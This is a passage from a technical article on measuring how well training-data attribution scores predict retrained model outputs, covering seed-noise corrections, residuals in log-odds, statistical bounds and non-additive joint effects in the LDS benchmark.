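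Their bound on the corrected estimate's error is proportional to (1 + λ/R)√(R/N), which is smallest when R equals λ. For the median CIFAR-10 query, the bound is smallest at three or four runs per subset, but only about 3% higher at two. For the two language banks, it is smallest at two. With 500 runs in total, 250 subsets with two runs each may therefore be a better choice than the usual 100 subsets with five.

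Vary and colleagues estimated the conventional five-run LDS to the same accuracy with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings by using two runs per subset and calculating what five would have given. Plain averaging is especially inefficient on CIFAR-10, where the correlation is still about 8% too low with 20 runs per subset.

### When the noise estimate is unreliable

The noise correction divides by an estimate of the averaged outputs' reliability, which is risky if the estimate can be close to zero. Reliability is the share of the averaged outputs' variance that comes from F(S), and it equals 1 / (1 + λ/R).

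In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied Spearman's correction to two measures of how difficult a training image is, using two training seeds. They did this separately for each of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image set. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction has infinite mean squared error under mild conditions, even if the reliabilities and the correlation come from separate seeds.

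This correction applies to only one of the LDS's two variables, because the attribution scores are fixed, but the danger remains. For the median CIFAR-10 query, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.37. Under the normal noise model that Li and Ni analyse, the estimated variance of F(S) would be zero or negative for about 1% of queries with that reliability when 100 subsets are used, and for about 13% when 25 are used.

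Vary and colleagues avoid absurd results by setting the correlation to 0 in these cases and otherwise limiting it to the range from −1 to 1. In their experiments they also kept the estimated variance of F(S) at or above a quarter of the variance of the averaged outputs. The correction can therefore at most double the correlation, which is not enough when λ/R is above 3. These rules are sensible for an average over many queries, but they can mislead an auditor interested in a single query, who may take a correlation set to 0 to mean that the attribution scores explain nothing when the retrainings were too noisy to show how much they explain.

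Li and Ni propose correcting only when the reliability is significantly above zero, and then dividing by its upper confidence bound. In a simulation with 500 units, this gave a mean squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation. Using the upper bound tends to make the correction too small and so overstate the unexplained share, which is better for an auditor than understating it.

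### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores contain random error of their own. They depend on which trained model supplied the gradients and, for TRAK, on the random projection. Averaging the scores from several independent models reduces this error and raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues estimate the attribution noise-to-signal ratio, c, from the disagreement between models. If K models give a correlation of r, they predict that E models will give

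r × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E)).

Their forecasts for larger ensembles were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. Most forecasts used only two models, but the one for single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five.

An auditor should not apply this correction to a set of scores that already exists, even though it resembles the seed-noise correction. Removing seed noise gives a better estimate of how good the scores are because that noise is a flaw in the test, but noise in the scores is part of what the auditor is testing. Suppose c is 1 and the scores from a single model explain 25% of the variance. Averaging over very many models would produce scores that explain 50%, but the original scores still leave 75% unexplained.

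*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, a method that calculates influence functions more accurately than EK-FAC by refining its answer over hundreds of iterations. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. These scores correspond to explained shares of 27% and 38%, before any correction for seed noise.

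### The highest published scores

The highest scores in recent papers come from tests without seed noise. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the data order, the initial parameters and every other random choice, then ask how this one model would have turned out with different training data. This makes λ 0, so converting their scores requires no noise correction. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight in training, and they test it by removing a small random part of the data.

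Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and attributed the loss on arithmetic problems to short stretches of training. All the scores in the table are for exact derivatives.

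| Test | Data removed | LDS | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Gemma-2B language model, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.909 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.778 | 37% |
| TinyStories, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 | 0.9% |
| TinyStories, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.996 | 0.7% |
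| 100 training steps as arithmetic skill first appears, Lee and colleagues | 1% | 0.86 | 24% |
| 100 training steps at three other stages, Lee and colleagues | 1% | at least 0.99 | at most 2% |

These results are impressive, and on TinyStories the unexplained share is close to zero. But each share applies only to the amount of data removed in that test. On CIFAR-10, the unexplained share more than doubles when the removal grows from 1% to 5%. Ilyas and Engstrom also found lower scores as they removed up to 20% of the data. They attribute the decline to curvature, because a derivative describes the response to small changes and the true response departs from that linear estimate as the changes grow. The scores in the table don't support claims about random halves of the training data.

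The length of training matters too. Lee and colleagues got an LDS of up to 0.996 over 25 training steps. When they tried to attribute a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the derivatives fixed the overflow, but the LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. That would leave 95% to 97% of the variance unexplained. With 12 subsets per seed, neither LDS was distinguishable from zero.

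Fixing the seed also changes what is being tested, because F(S) is an average over training randomness, while these tests use the output from one seed. Lee and colleagues compared the scores of the same blocks of training text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues prove that, for random subsets of equal size, the Pearson correlation between two sets of summed scores equals the correlation between the two sets of individual scores. So if each run's scores predict that run's output almost perfectly, but correlate at only 0.09 with another run's scores, they explain less than 1% of the variance in the other run's output. This calculation is rough because it treats a rank correlation as a Pearson correlation. Even so, scores that leave 1% unexplained for one model could be nearly useless for predicting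 the result of retraining with a new seed.

Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would perfectly predict the expected output. But each query takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and this has to be repeated for every seed. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, saves computation by combining queries. On CIFAR-10, it used 100 backward passes through training for 500 queries, while the exact calculation needs 500 passes. With 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.454, which corresponds to an explained share of about 22%, compared with 84% for the exact scores.

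### Averages over queries

A published LDS is nearly always an average over queries, and squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares. If r varies from query to query, then

mean of r² = (mean of r)² + variance of r.

Suppose that half of the queries have a correlation of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The average correlation is 0.5, and squaring it gives an explained share of 25%. The mean explained share is actually 41%, so squaring the average underestimates how much the scores explain overall. But it greatly overestimates the share for the queries with a correlation of 0.1, where the scores explain only 1% of the variance.

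Lee and colleagues report such a case in a test on their smaller model, before it could solve any of the held-out arithmetic problems. The average LDS was 0.61, but two of the eight queries failed validation. If those two had an LDS near 0, the other six averaged about 0.81. The mean explained share across all eight would then be about 51%, while converting the average LDS gives 39%. A reader interested in one of the two failed queries could not tell from either figure that it had failed.

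A high average limits how many queries can have low correlations, but some still can. With an average correlation of 0.9, up to a fifth of the queries could have a correlation of 0.5, and thus an unexplained share of 75%, if the rest had a correlation of 1. Such queries are harder to detect when the query set is small. Ilyas and Engstrom averaged over 50 test images for CIFAR-10 and 32 questions for Gemma-2B.

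Researchers who have the retrained outputs can convert each query separately, using its own λ, and report the whole distribution. Vary and colleagues' retraining banks are public, so anyone can already do this for a new set of scores on their three data sets. But the spread between queries will include sampling error. When the true correlation is 0, an estimate from 12 subsets has a standard deviation of about 0.3. This is roughly the spread that Lee and colleagues saw between queries in their full-run test, so those differences may be mostly due to chance. Sampling error also inflates the squared correlations, by up to about 0.01 per query with 100 subsets and 0.09 with 12.

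### How well the normal model fits

Vary and colleagues' 220 settings differ in the data set, the attribution method, the number of runs per subset and the number of models behind the scores. In all of them, the gap between the Spearman and Pearson correlations matched the normal model's prediction to within 0.006. An error of that size would change an explained share by about one percentage point at most, so the conversion formula is not a serious source of error for these data sets. However, the comparison uses averages over queries, so errors in opposite directions for individual queries could cancel out.

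Vary and colleagues also tested normality more directly. They measured how far each pair of prediction and output lies from the centre of the cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape. They also measured the outputs' excess kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, averaging more runs reduced both departures from normality, which suggests that the departures came mainly from seed noise. On QNLI, the kurtosis fit the normal model after averaging, but the distances did not.

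The conversion assumes that F(S) and G(S) are jointly normal once the noise is gone, and the evidence for this is weakest on WikiText-2. Both departures from normality grew there with more averaging, which removes noise, so the extreme values probably belong to F(S) itself. The estimate that EK-FAC leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained comes from the same data set.

None of these tests can detect an effect that is absent from the subsets in the bank, such as the rare jump in the earlier counterexample. The unexplained share from the conversion is therefore an estimate, not a bound. More seeds and queries would make it more precise but would not rule out a much larger true value, because they reuse the same subsets.

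## Measuring the residual in units of model output

An auditor cannot tell from an unexplained share whether a forecast is typically off by 0.1 or by 3 units of log-odds. The retrained models used to compute an LDS have outputs in log-odds, but ranking them discards the units. Anyone who has the original outputs and the summed scores for each subset can measure the residual in log-odds without training another model.

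In this section's running example, an auditor studies a single image-classifier query by training two models on each of 400 random halves of the training data. Across subsets, the expected output F(S) has a mean of 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a variance of 1. Seed noise also has a variance of 1. The summed scores G(S) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their Pearson correlation with F(S) is 0.6. With two runs per subset, the LDS is about 0.47. In practice, the auditor would have only estimates of these values.

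### Calibrating on some subsets and testing on others

1. Choose 100 of the 400 subsets at random for calibration.
2. On those subsets, fit a straight line that predicts the average output from G(S).
3. Use the line to compute a calibrated prediction P(S) for each of the other 300 subsets.
4. Subtract P(S) from the outputs on those 300 subsets to get the residuals.

The best slope is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.6 × 1 / 0.2, or 3. The intercept is 1.0 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, so P(S) = 3 × G(S) − 0.5. A slope of 3 means the raw scores need to be three times as large to serve as forecasts.

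Seed noise lowers a correlation. It also makes the slope and intercept less precise, but it doesn't bias them, because it affects only the quantity being predicted. With 100 calibration subsets, the slope has a standard error of about 0.5, which is small enough to rule out a slope of 1.

The residuals must come from subsets that weren't used to fit the line, because a fitted line follows the noise in its own data. Errors in the fitted line add about 0.02 to the mean squared residual on new subsets, which the figures below ignore. If the scores were fitted to retrained models, as with datamodels, that fit must leave out the test subsets too. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), a kernel model, which can represent nonlinear effects, had a lower residual error than a linear one whether 20% or 80% of the subsets went into the fit.

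Calibration improves forecasts for other random halves, but it does not fix the level of individual scores, which subsets of equal size cannot reveal.

### Three parts of the squared error

Let μ and σ stand for the mean and standard deviation across subsets. For any prediction P, calibrated or not, the mean squared residual is

(μ_F − μ_P)² + (σ_P − rσ_F)² + (1 − r²)σ_F².

Multiplying 1 − R² in Geertsema and Geertsema's formula by σ_F² and completing the square gives three terms: the squared difference of means, the scale error and the unexplained part.

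For the raw sums in the example, the difference of means contributes 0.25 to the mean squared residual, the scale error contributes (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and the unexplained part contributes 0.64. The total is 1.05, so the typical (root-mean-square) residual is 1.02. Always guessing the mean output would do slightly better, with a typical residual of 1.

Calibration removes the first two parts and leaves 0.64, whose square root gives a typical residual of 0.80. If the forecast is 73%, an error of that size puts the true figure at 55% or 86%. The scores reduce the typical error by only a fifth compared with guessing the mean. If F depends on G nonlinearly, fitting a curve could reduce the unexplained part further, but some of it may come from joint effects that no additive method can capture.

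Several common measures combine the three parts differently. Normalised squared error is the mean squared residual divided by the variance of F, and R-squared is 1 minus that. Lin's concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, measures how closely the points follow the line F = P:

2rσ_Fσ_P / (σ_F² + σ_P² + (μ_F − μ_P)²).

| Measure | What it penalises | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
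|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation squared | Unexplained part only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| R-squared | All three parts | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Normalised squared error | All three parts | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Lin's coefficient | All three, but favours equal spread | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Lin's coefficient is the least suitable for judging forecasts because it is highest when the predictions have the same standard deviation as F, whereas squared error is lowest when their standard deviation is r times that of F. Stretching the calibrated predictions in the example to a standard deviation of 1 would raise Lin's coefficient from 0.53 to 0.60 but also raise the mean squared residual from 0.64 to 0.80.

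Ilyas and Engstrom plot MAGIC's raw predictions against retrained losses and describe them as well scaled. For the two baseline methods, they first rescale the predictions to have the same variance as the true losses. If the means agree, matching the variances gives a mean squared residual of 2(1 − r)σ_F². On CIFAR-10, the existing methods had an LDS of about 0.25, which puts the error at about 1.5 times the variance of F. A least-squares fit would shrink the spread of the rescaled predictions to about a quarter and bring the error just below the variance. The rescaling therefore causes part of the wide scatter around the diagonal in such a plot. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling, which is stronger evidence that their magnitudes are accurate than its LDS of 0.96.

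### Removing seed noise with two runs

The auditor never observes F(S), only the outputs of individual runs. In the example, the squared residual averages 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 for a single run and 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14 for a two-run average. Both overstate the squared error in predicting F(S), which is 0.64.

Multiplying the residuals of two runs on the same subset removes this bias. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two outputs minus P(S). If the seeds are independent of each other and of P, then

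E[e₁e₂ | S] = E[e₁ | S] × E[e₂ | S]

= (F(S) − P(S))².

Averaging the product over subsets therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared residual. Suppose the calibrated prediction for one subset is 1.4 and the two runs give 2.9 and 1.1. The residuals are 1.5 and −0.3, and their product is −0.45. A squared error can't be negative, but this product must stay in the average because dropping it or replacing it with zero would bias the estimate.

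With more than two runs, one can average the products over all pairs. This average equals the squared average residual minus s²/R, where R is the number of runs and s² is the variance of the outputs between runs. Vary and colleagues use the same subtraction to estimate the variance of F(S), and with two runs their estimate amounts to the covariance between the runs across subsets. Dividing the average product by that covariance gives a normalised squared error corrected for seed noise.

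Independent seeds matter here. Every run in the CIFAR-10 and QNLI banks has its own seed, but all 400 subsets in the WikiText-2 bank share the same 20 seeds, so a data order that happens to raise the loss can raise it for many subsets at once. The expected product is still correct, but averaging over more subsets doesn't remove the shared error. Vary and colleagues subtract each seed's average output across subsets before they estimate the noise. This removes the shared offset, but the mean of F is then estimated from 20 seeds, however many subsets there are.

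### Magnitudes in recent papers

If a paper reports σ_F, the spread of its retrained outputs, readers can roughly convert its LDS into a residual in units of model output, since the typical residual after calibration is σ_F√(1 − r²). Lee and colleagues report this spread for four 100-step stretches of training, as the standard deviation of the change in loss when 1% of the data is removed. It was 0.000266 before the model had learned the arithmetic skill and 0.0000061 once it had, 44 times smaller. The LDS was at least 0.99 in both cases, so under the normal model the typical residual is at most about 0.000036 in the earlier stretch and 0.0000008 in the later one.

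The residual was largest in the stretch of training where the skill first appeared. The LDS there was 0.86 and the spread was 0.000227, so the typical residual was about 0.00011. Over training, the loss fell about 600-fold, from 0.342 to 0.00055. Relative to the remaining loss, removing data had a larger effect at the end (1.1%) than at the start (0.08%). An auditor therefore needs to decide whether absolute or relative change matters before comparing residuals across stages of training.

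Heidari and colleagues report errors on subsets held out of the fit. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different selections of facts about sport and music. On new selections, a linear datamodel had an R-squared of 0.58, compared with 0.67 for their tensor model, which allows joint effects, and 0.73 for an ensemble of tensor models. On an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, the linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.69 after 512 retrainings and 0.67 after 1,024. Doubling the number of retrainings barely reduced the error, which suggests that the form of the predictor was the main limit. The best tensor model had an error of 0.07.

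Chen and colleagues report both the LDS and the relative error in the size of the scores, measured against exact influence scores rather than retrained outputs. Their methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures. In the CIFAR-10 test where SPELL got an LDS of 0.45, its scores had a relative error of 78%. A second method, MAGE, had a lower LDS of 0.34 but a relative error of 16%.

The pooled error and the LDS can lead to different conclusions because they weight queries differently. The total size of a query's influence scores varies by more than eight orders of magnitude across queries, and a quarter of the queries account for 99% of the sum of squares. The pooled error depends almost entirely on those queries, while the LDS counts all queries equally. In a larger test with 1,000 queries and 500 passes, MAGE's pooled error was 0.45%, but its average error per query was 45%. A pooled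 squared error can be small even when a method fails completely on most queries, so an auditor should ask for the residual on each query.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trace absolute error to its sources by studying the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step. Many attribution methods assume plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. On a small digit classifier, correcting this mismatch removed part of the error, and more of it at lower learning rates. Almost all the rest came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters change. The correction raised the classifier's rank correlation only from 0.72 to 0.79 at the lowest learning rate, but raised GPT-2's from 0.48 to 0.84. Such a mismatch can distort the estimates for different examples by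 different amounts, which a single calibration slope cannot correct.

For logistic regression models, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) compares the predicted and actual effects of removing sets of training examples, in units of the chosen metric. It recomputes the metric at the predicted parameters, which avoids the linear approximation error that Koh and colleagues saw for the loss.

*RL-IF* reports its attribution comparison as a table of LDS values, with 0.19 and 0.22 for its full method on two simulated robots. To convert those values into an error in the agent's performance, a reader would also need the spread of performance across the retrained agents.

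### From an estimate to a bound

The estimate of 0.64 in the example comes from 300 subsets, so it has sampling error. If the residuals and the seed noise are normal, the product e₁e₂ has variance 2v² + 2vs + s², where v is the mean squared residual and s here is the noise variance of one run. This variance is 3.1 in the example, so the standard error of the estimate is √(3.1/300), or 0.10. An approximate 95% upper limit is 0.81, which corresponds to a typical residual of 0.90. This limit is reasonable for routine use, but rare large residuals can make it too low.

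A stricter bound is possible if the output has a limited range. Suppose the auditor clips every probability to between 1% and 99% before converting it to log-odds, and clips the predictions in the same way. The range then has width L = 9.2, and clipping affects so few runs in the example that the other figures barely change. Each product e₁e₂ lies between −L²/4 and L². An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then implies that, with confidence 1 − δ,

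mean squared residual ≤ estimate + (5/4)L² × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of independently drawn test subsets. With m = 300 and 95% confidence, the added margin is 7.5. The bound is 8.1, or a typical residual of 2.8 units, which is useless when guessing the mean gives a typical residual of 1. To get a margin of u, one needs

m = (25/32) × L⁴ × ln(1/δ) / u².

Showing that the scores beat guessing the mean requires a margin of 0.36, and therefore about 129,000 subsets.

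Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution in the range, one whose values are all at the two extremes. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound in 2009 that uses the measured variance V of the products. The margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ) / m) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where B is the width of the products' range, here 1.25L². With 300 subsets, the margin falls from 7.5 to 3.3. A margin of 0.36 needs about 3,300 subsets, or 6,600 training runs. That is far fewer than 129,000 subsets, but still more than most auditors could afford.

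If the output is the probability itself, L falls to 1, but with 300 subsets the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is still 0.088. Even if the estimated error were zero, the bound would allow a typical error of 0.30 in the probability.

Unless the range is limited, no number of subsets gives a bound on the mean squared residual that holds for every possible distribution. A jump that occurs in one random half in 4,096 would probably be missing from all 300 subsets. If the jump is J units high, it could still add as much as about J²/4,096 to the mean squared residual. J can be arbitrarily large, so the data cannot rule out any particular value of the mean.

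The auditor then has to make an assumption that limits rare events, such as a cap on the variance of e₁e₂. If that variance is at most 6, about twice its value in the example, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality adds a margin of √(19 × 6/300), or 0.62, at 95% confidence. The mean squared residual is then at most 1.26, which corresponds to a typical residual of 1.12. This bound is tighter than the ones for clipped outputs, but only because the assumption rules out rare jumps large enough to raise the mean substantially.

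### Bounds for a new random subset

The mean squared residual also limits how often a developer who retrains on another random half of the data can get a large residual. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the mean squared residual is at most B, then F differs from P by at least t on at most B/t² of the subsets. With B = 1.26, at most 14% of random halves have a residual of 3 units or more in either direction. At most 5% have a residual above about 5.0 units, and at most 1% have one above about 11.2, which is wider than the whole clipped range.

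Counting residuals gives a much better limit and needs no assumption about their distribution. Suppose none of m test subsets has an absolute residual above t. If a share q of all random subsets had residuals above t, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m),

which is close to 3/m. With 300 test subsets, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of random subsets exceed t. The argument still works if t is the largest residual observed, so there is no need to choose a threshold in advance.

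In the example, the largest of the 300 residuals would typically be about 3.3 when the auditor averages the two runs for each subset. The auditor can use the ninth-largest residual, about 2.3, as a limit that no more than 5% of subsets should exceed. This limit would be too low only if fewer than nine of the 300 subsets lay beyond the true 5% point, which would happen 3.4% of the time.

These limits include seed noise because they apply to the average of two new runs on a new subset, which is what a developer would observe, and not to F(S). If seed noise is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, then whenever F(S) is more than t from the prediction, the noise moves the observed output further away at least half of the time. So if at most 1% of observed residuals exceed 3.3, at most 2% of the true residuals, measured from F(S), do.

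More runs per subset give tighter limits. Averaging all 40 runs per subset in Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 bank reduces the noise variance for the median query to about 9% of the variance of F(S). An auditor who used 100 of the bank's subsets for calibration would have 200 left for testing, enough to put an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of subsets whose residual exceeds the largest one seen in testing.

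The table compares the limits in the example. The limits in the first two rows hold with 95% confidence, and the third row shows what the auditor would typically find with enough runs to remove the noise.

| Method | Limit for 5% of subsets | Limit for 1% of subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, mean squared residual at most 1.26 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Counting residuals, two-run averages | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Counting residuals, no seed noise | 1.7 | 2.4 |
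| Normal residuals with a known standard deviation of 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Even the limits from counting are wide in practice. If the forecast is 73% and the residual can be as large as 3.3 units, the probability could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

Conformal prediction, a method that turns past residuals into prediction intervals, gives a slightly different guarantee. With 300 test subsets, the residual of one new subset has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 15th-largest test residual. In the example, that limit is about 2.1, compared with 2.3 from counting. It is lower because the 5% is an average over the possible sets of 300 test subsets, and some sets could give a limit that more than 5% of future residuals exceed. The counting method protects against this with 95% confidence, so an auditor who will publish one limit and rely on it repeatedly should use the counting method.

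Each of these guarantees covers a single query. To cover 2,000 queries at once, the auditor can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 2,000. With 300 test subsets, the share of subsets whose residual may exceed the largest one observed then rises from 1% to 3.5% for each query. This holds even though all the queries share the same retrained models.

The guarantees cover only subsets drawn in the same way as the test subsets, with the same sampling fraction and training recipe. A model can have a low average error on random subsets and still predict the effect of a chosen removal badly, as Heidari and colleagues' reasoning task shows. They removed all the groups that taught one fact needed for the answer and compared the predicted and actual changes. A model with selected three-way interactions had a squared error of 0.27 on random subsets, compared with 0.67 for the linear datamodel. But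 its typical error on the chosen removals was 6.3, compared with the linear datamodel's 2.7.

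## Separating wrong scores from effects that no sum can express

A residual comes partly from wrong attribution scores and partly from joint effects that no set of scores can express. Suppose a model answers a query correctly only if it was trained on exactly one of two examples, A and B, perhaps because each shows a convention that works alone but clashes with the other. Let F be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let random training subsets include each example with probability one half. Adding A raises F by 1 if B is absent and lowers it by 1 if B is present, so A's average influence is 0, and so is B's. The best additive predictor therefore gives both examples a weight of 0 and always predicts 0.5, which explains none of the variance of F.

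Whatever scores a method gives to A, B and the rest of the data, the sums have a Pearson and a Spearman correlation of zero with F, or an undefined one if the sums never vary. A low LDS on such a query is therefore not evidence against the attribution method.

This limit applies to nearly every method in use because they add up scores. Heidari and colleagues prove that using the same list of scores for every subset always gives an additive predictor, however the scores are calculated.

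### How the squared residual splits

An expansion from harmonic analysis, which Saunshi and colleagues apply to training data, separates the two sources of error. Let xᵢ be 1 if example i is in the subset S and 0 if it is not, and suppose each example enters S independently with probability α. Define

uᵢ = (xᵢ − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Each uᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. So does any product of different u's, and two different products are always uncorrelated. Every function of the subset has exactly one expansion in these products:

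F(S) = c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖuᵢuⱼuₖ + …

Here c₀ is the mean of F, the terms with a single u form the additive part, and the terms with products of two or more u's are joint effects. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of F is the sum of all the squared coefficients except c₀². The non-additive variance, V, is the part of that sum that comes from the joint effects.

Adding example i to a subset raises uᵢ by 1/√(α(1 − α)). The joint effects involving i average to zero over the other examples, so the average influence of example i is aᵢ = cᵢ / √(α(1 − α)).

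Now take a predictor that adds up weights wᵢ and a constant. In its residual, the coefficient on uᵢ is √(α(1 − α)) × (aᵢ − wᵢ), and the joint effects keep their original coefficients. Fitting the constant makes the mean residual zero. Squaring what remains and averaging over subsets gives

mean squared residual = α(1 − α) × Σ(wᵢ − aᵢ)² + V.

The sum is zero when each example's weight equals its average influence, so these averages are the weights of the best additive predictor. Saunshi and colleagues prove this for any sampling fraction, while Ilyas and colleagues had proved it only for random halves.

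Many small errors can add as much to the residual as a few large ones. If 50,000 scores are each wrong by 0.01 units of log-odds, they add 50,000 × 0.0001 / 4, or 1.25, to the mean squared residual at α = 0.5. Five scores each wrong by a full unit add the same amount. The five large errors would badly mislead someone reading a list of top examples, while the 50,000 small ones would barely change the list. The residual alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

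### Subsets of fixed size

The LDS uses subsets of equal size, which makes the xᵢ slightly dependent: if one example is in, the others are a little less likely to be. With n training examples, and eᵢ for the error in score i, the identity becomes

mean squared residual = α(1 − α) × n/(n − 1) × Σ(eᵢ − ē)² + V,

where ē is the average error. An error shared by every score disappears, just as it does from the LDS. If all 50,000 scores above are too high by 0.01, the contribution of 1.25 falls to zero. The best weights are unique only up to a shared constant, and V refers to variation among subsets of that one size.

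In the earlier table with examples A, B, C and D, the best straight-line prediction from the scores 1, 2, 3 and 5 left 51% of the variance of F unexplained. The best weights, −1.25, −1.25, 1.15 and 1.35, leave 35% unexplained. Wrong scores therefore account for 16 percentage points of the unexplained variance, and joint effects account for the other 35. Even a perfect attribution method could explain only 65% of the variance.

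### The same joint effect at different sampling fractions

How well a sum can predict depends on the sampling fraction as well as the data. The table gives the share explained by the best additive predictor for four simple rules, with each example entering the subset independently.

| The model answers correctly if the subset contains | Explained share, α = 0.5 | Explained share, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
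| Exactly one of two examples | 0% | 78% |
| Both of two examples | 67% | 95% |
| At least one of two examples | 67% | 18% |
| All seven of seven examples | 6% | 71% |

When the subsets keep 90% of the data (α = 0.9), the clash between A and B looks mostly additive, because B is nearly always present and adding A nearly always does harm. Near-duplicates look less additive at this α. If either of two copies is enough, a missing copy matters only when the other is missing too, which is rare at α = 0.9, and a sum cannot express that dependence. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* names the over-counting of near-duplicates as a known fault of additive group scores. An auditor should therefore not apply an estimate of V from random halves to small removals, or vice versa.

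### Estimating non-additive variance from pairs of subsets

The mean squared residual of any additive predictor is an upper limit on V, since errors in the scores can only increase that residual. In the previous section's example, where F has a variance of 1, the calibrated scores have a mean squared residual of 0.64, so V could be anything from 0 to 0.64. Fitting a full datamodel would narrow the range, but that can take hundreds of thousands of training runs.

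Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate V without fitting a datamodel, and later verification protocols build on it. It works as follows.

1. Draw a random subset S. Make a partner S′ by keeping each example's status, in or out, with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise.
2. Train on both subsets and multiply the two outputs.
3. Average the products over many pairs to estimate h(ρ), which the paper calls noise stability.
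4. Do this for a few small values of ρ, including 0, where the subsets are unrelated, and for ρ = 1, where they are identical.
5. Fit a low-degree polynomial with non-negative coefficients to the estimates.
6. Subtract the polynomial's constant and linear coefficients from h(1). The remainder is the estimate of V.

This works because each uᵢ has a correlation of ρ between S and S′, so a product of k different u's has a correlation of ρᵏ. Therefore

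h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …,

where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k examples. B₀ is the squared mean of F, B₁ is the additive variance, and the remaining terms add up to V. In the opening example, h(ρ) is 0.25 + 0.25ρ². If F depended on A alone, h(ρ) would be 0.25 + 0.25ρ. The two curves agree at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, and only the pairs in between tell them apart. The subsets in an ordinary LDS test are unrelated, so they give h(0) and, with repeated runs, h(1), but they cannot give the slope.

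The method also needs many evaluations of F because it has to estimate the slope at zero. An error of δ in the estimates of h becomes an error of about δ/ρ in the slope. A larger ρ reduces this error but increases the bias from effects that involve three or more examples, which is of order ρ². To get an error of ε, Saunshi and colleagues set ρ to √ε. The bias is then of order ε, and δ has to be of order ε^1.5, which takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations of F, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

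This number does not depend on the size of the training set, but fitting a linear datamodel for N examples takes on the order of N/ε² evaluations in the worst case, or fewer if only a few examples matter. These are orders of growth with unknown constants, and they assume F has a limited range.

### Why identical subsets need two runs

At ρ = 1 the method needs the average of F(S)², but squaring a single output adds the variance of the seed noise. When S and S′ differ and have their own seeds, the noise is independent and averages out of the product. All of the added variance therefore ends up in V.

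With one run per subset, a perfectly additive F would appear to have a non-additive variance of λ times its total variance. For the median CIFAR-10 query in the retraining bank of Vary and colleagues, λ is 3.43. Squaring the average of ten runs still leaves an excess of 0.34 times the total variance.

Multiplying the outputs of two runs with independent seeds removes the bias, as it did for the residuals in the previous section. The published algorithm treats F as a known function, so it squares one value. Saunshi and colleagues recommend averaging 10 to 50 runs to approximate F, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

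### What the 1,000-query experiment measured

Saunshi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, using the margin as the output. They trained on sets of 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000, which gave an average accuracy of about 71%. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten models on each subset. They trained 36,000 models in all, about an eighth as many as Ilyas and colleagues trained for their datamodels on random halves.

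Almost half of the queries had a normalised residual below 0.1. According to the paper, this suggests that a good linear fit exists for most queries. The paper also reports that the fit is best when models are confidently right or wrong on average, and much worse near the decision boundary.

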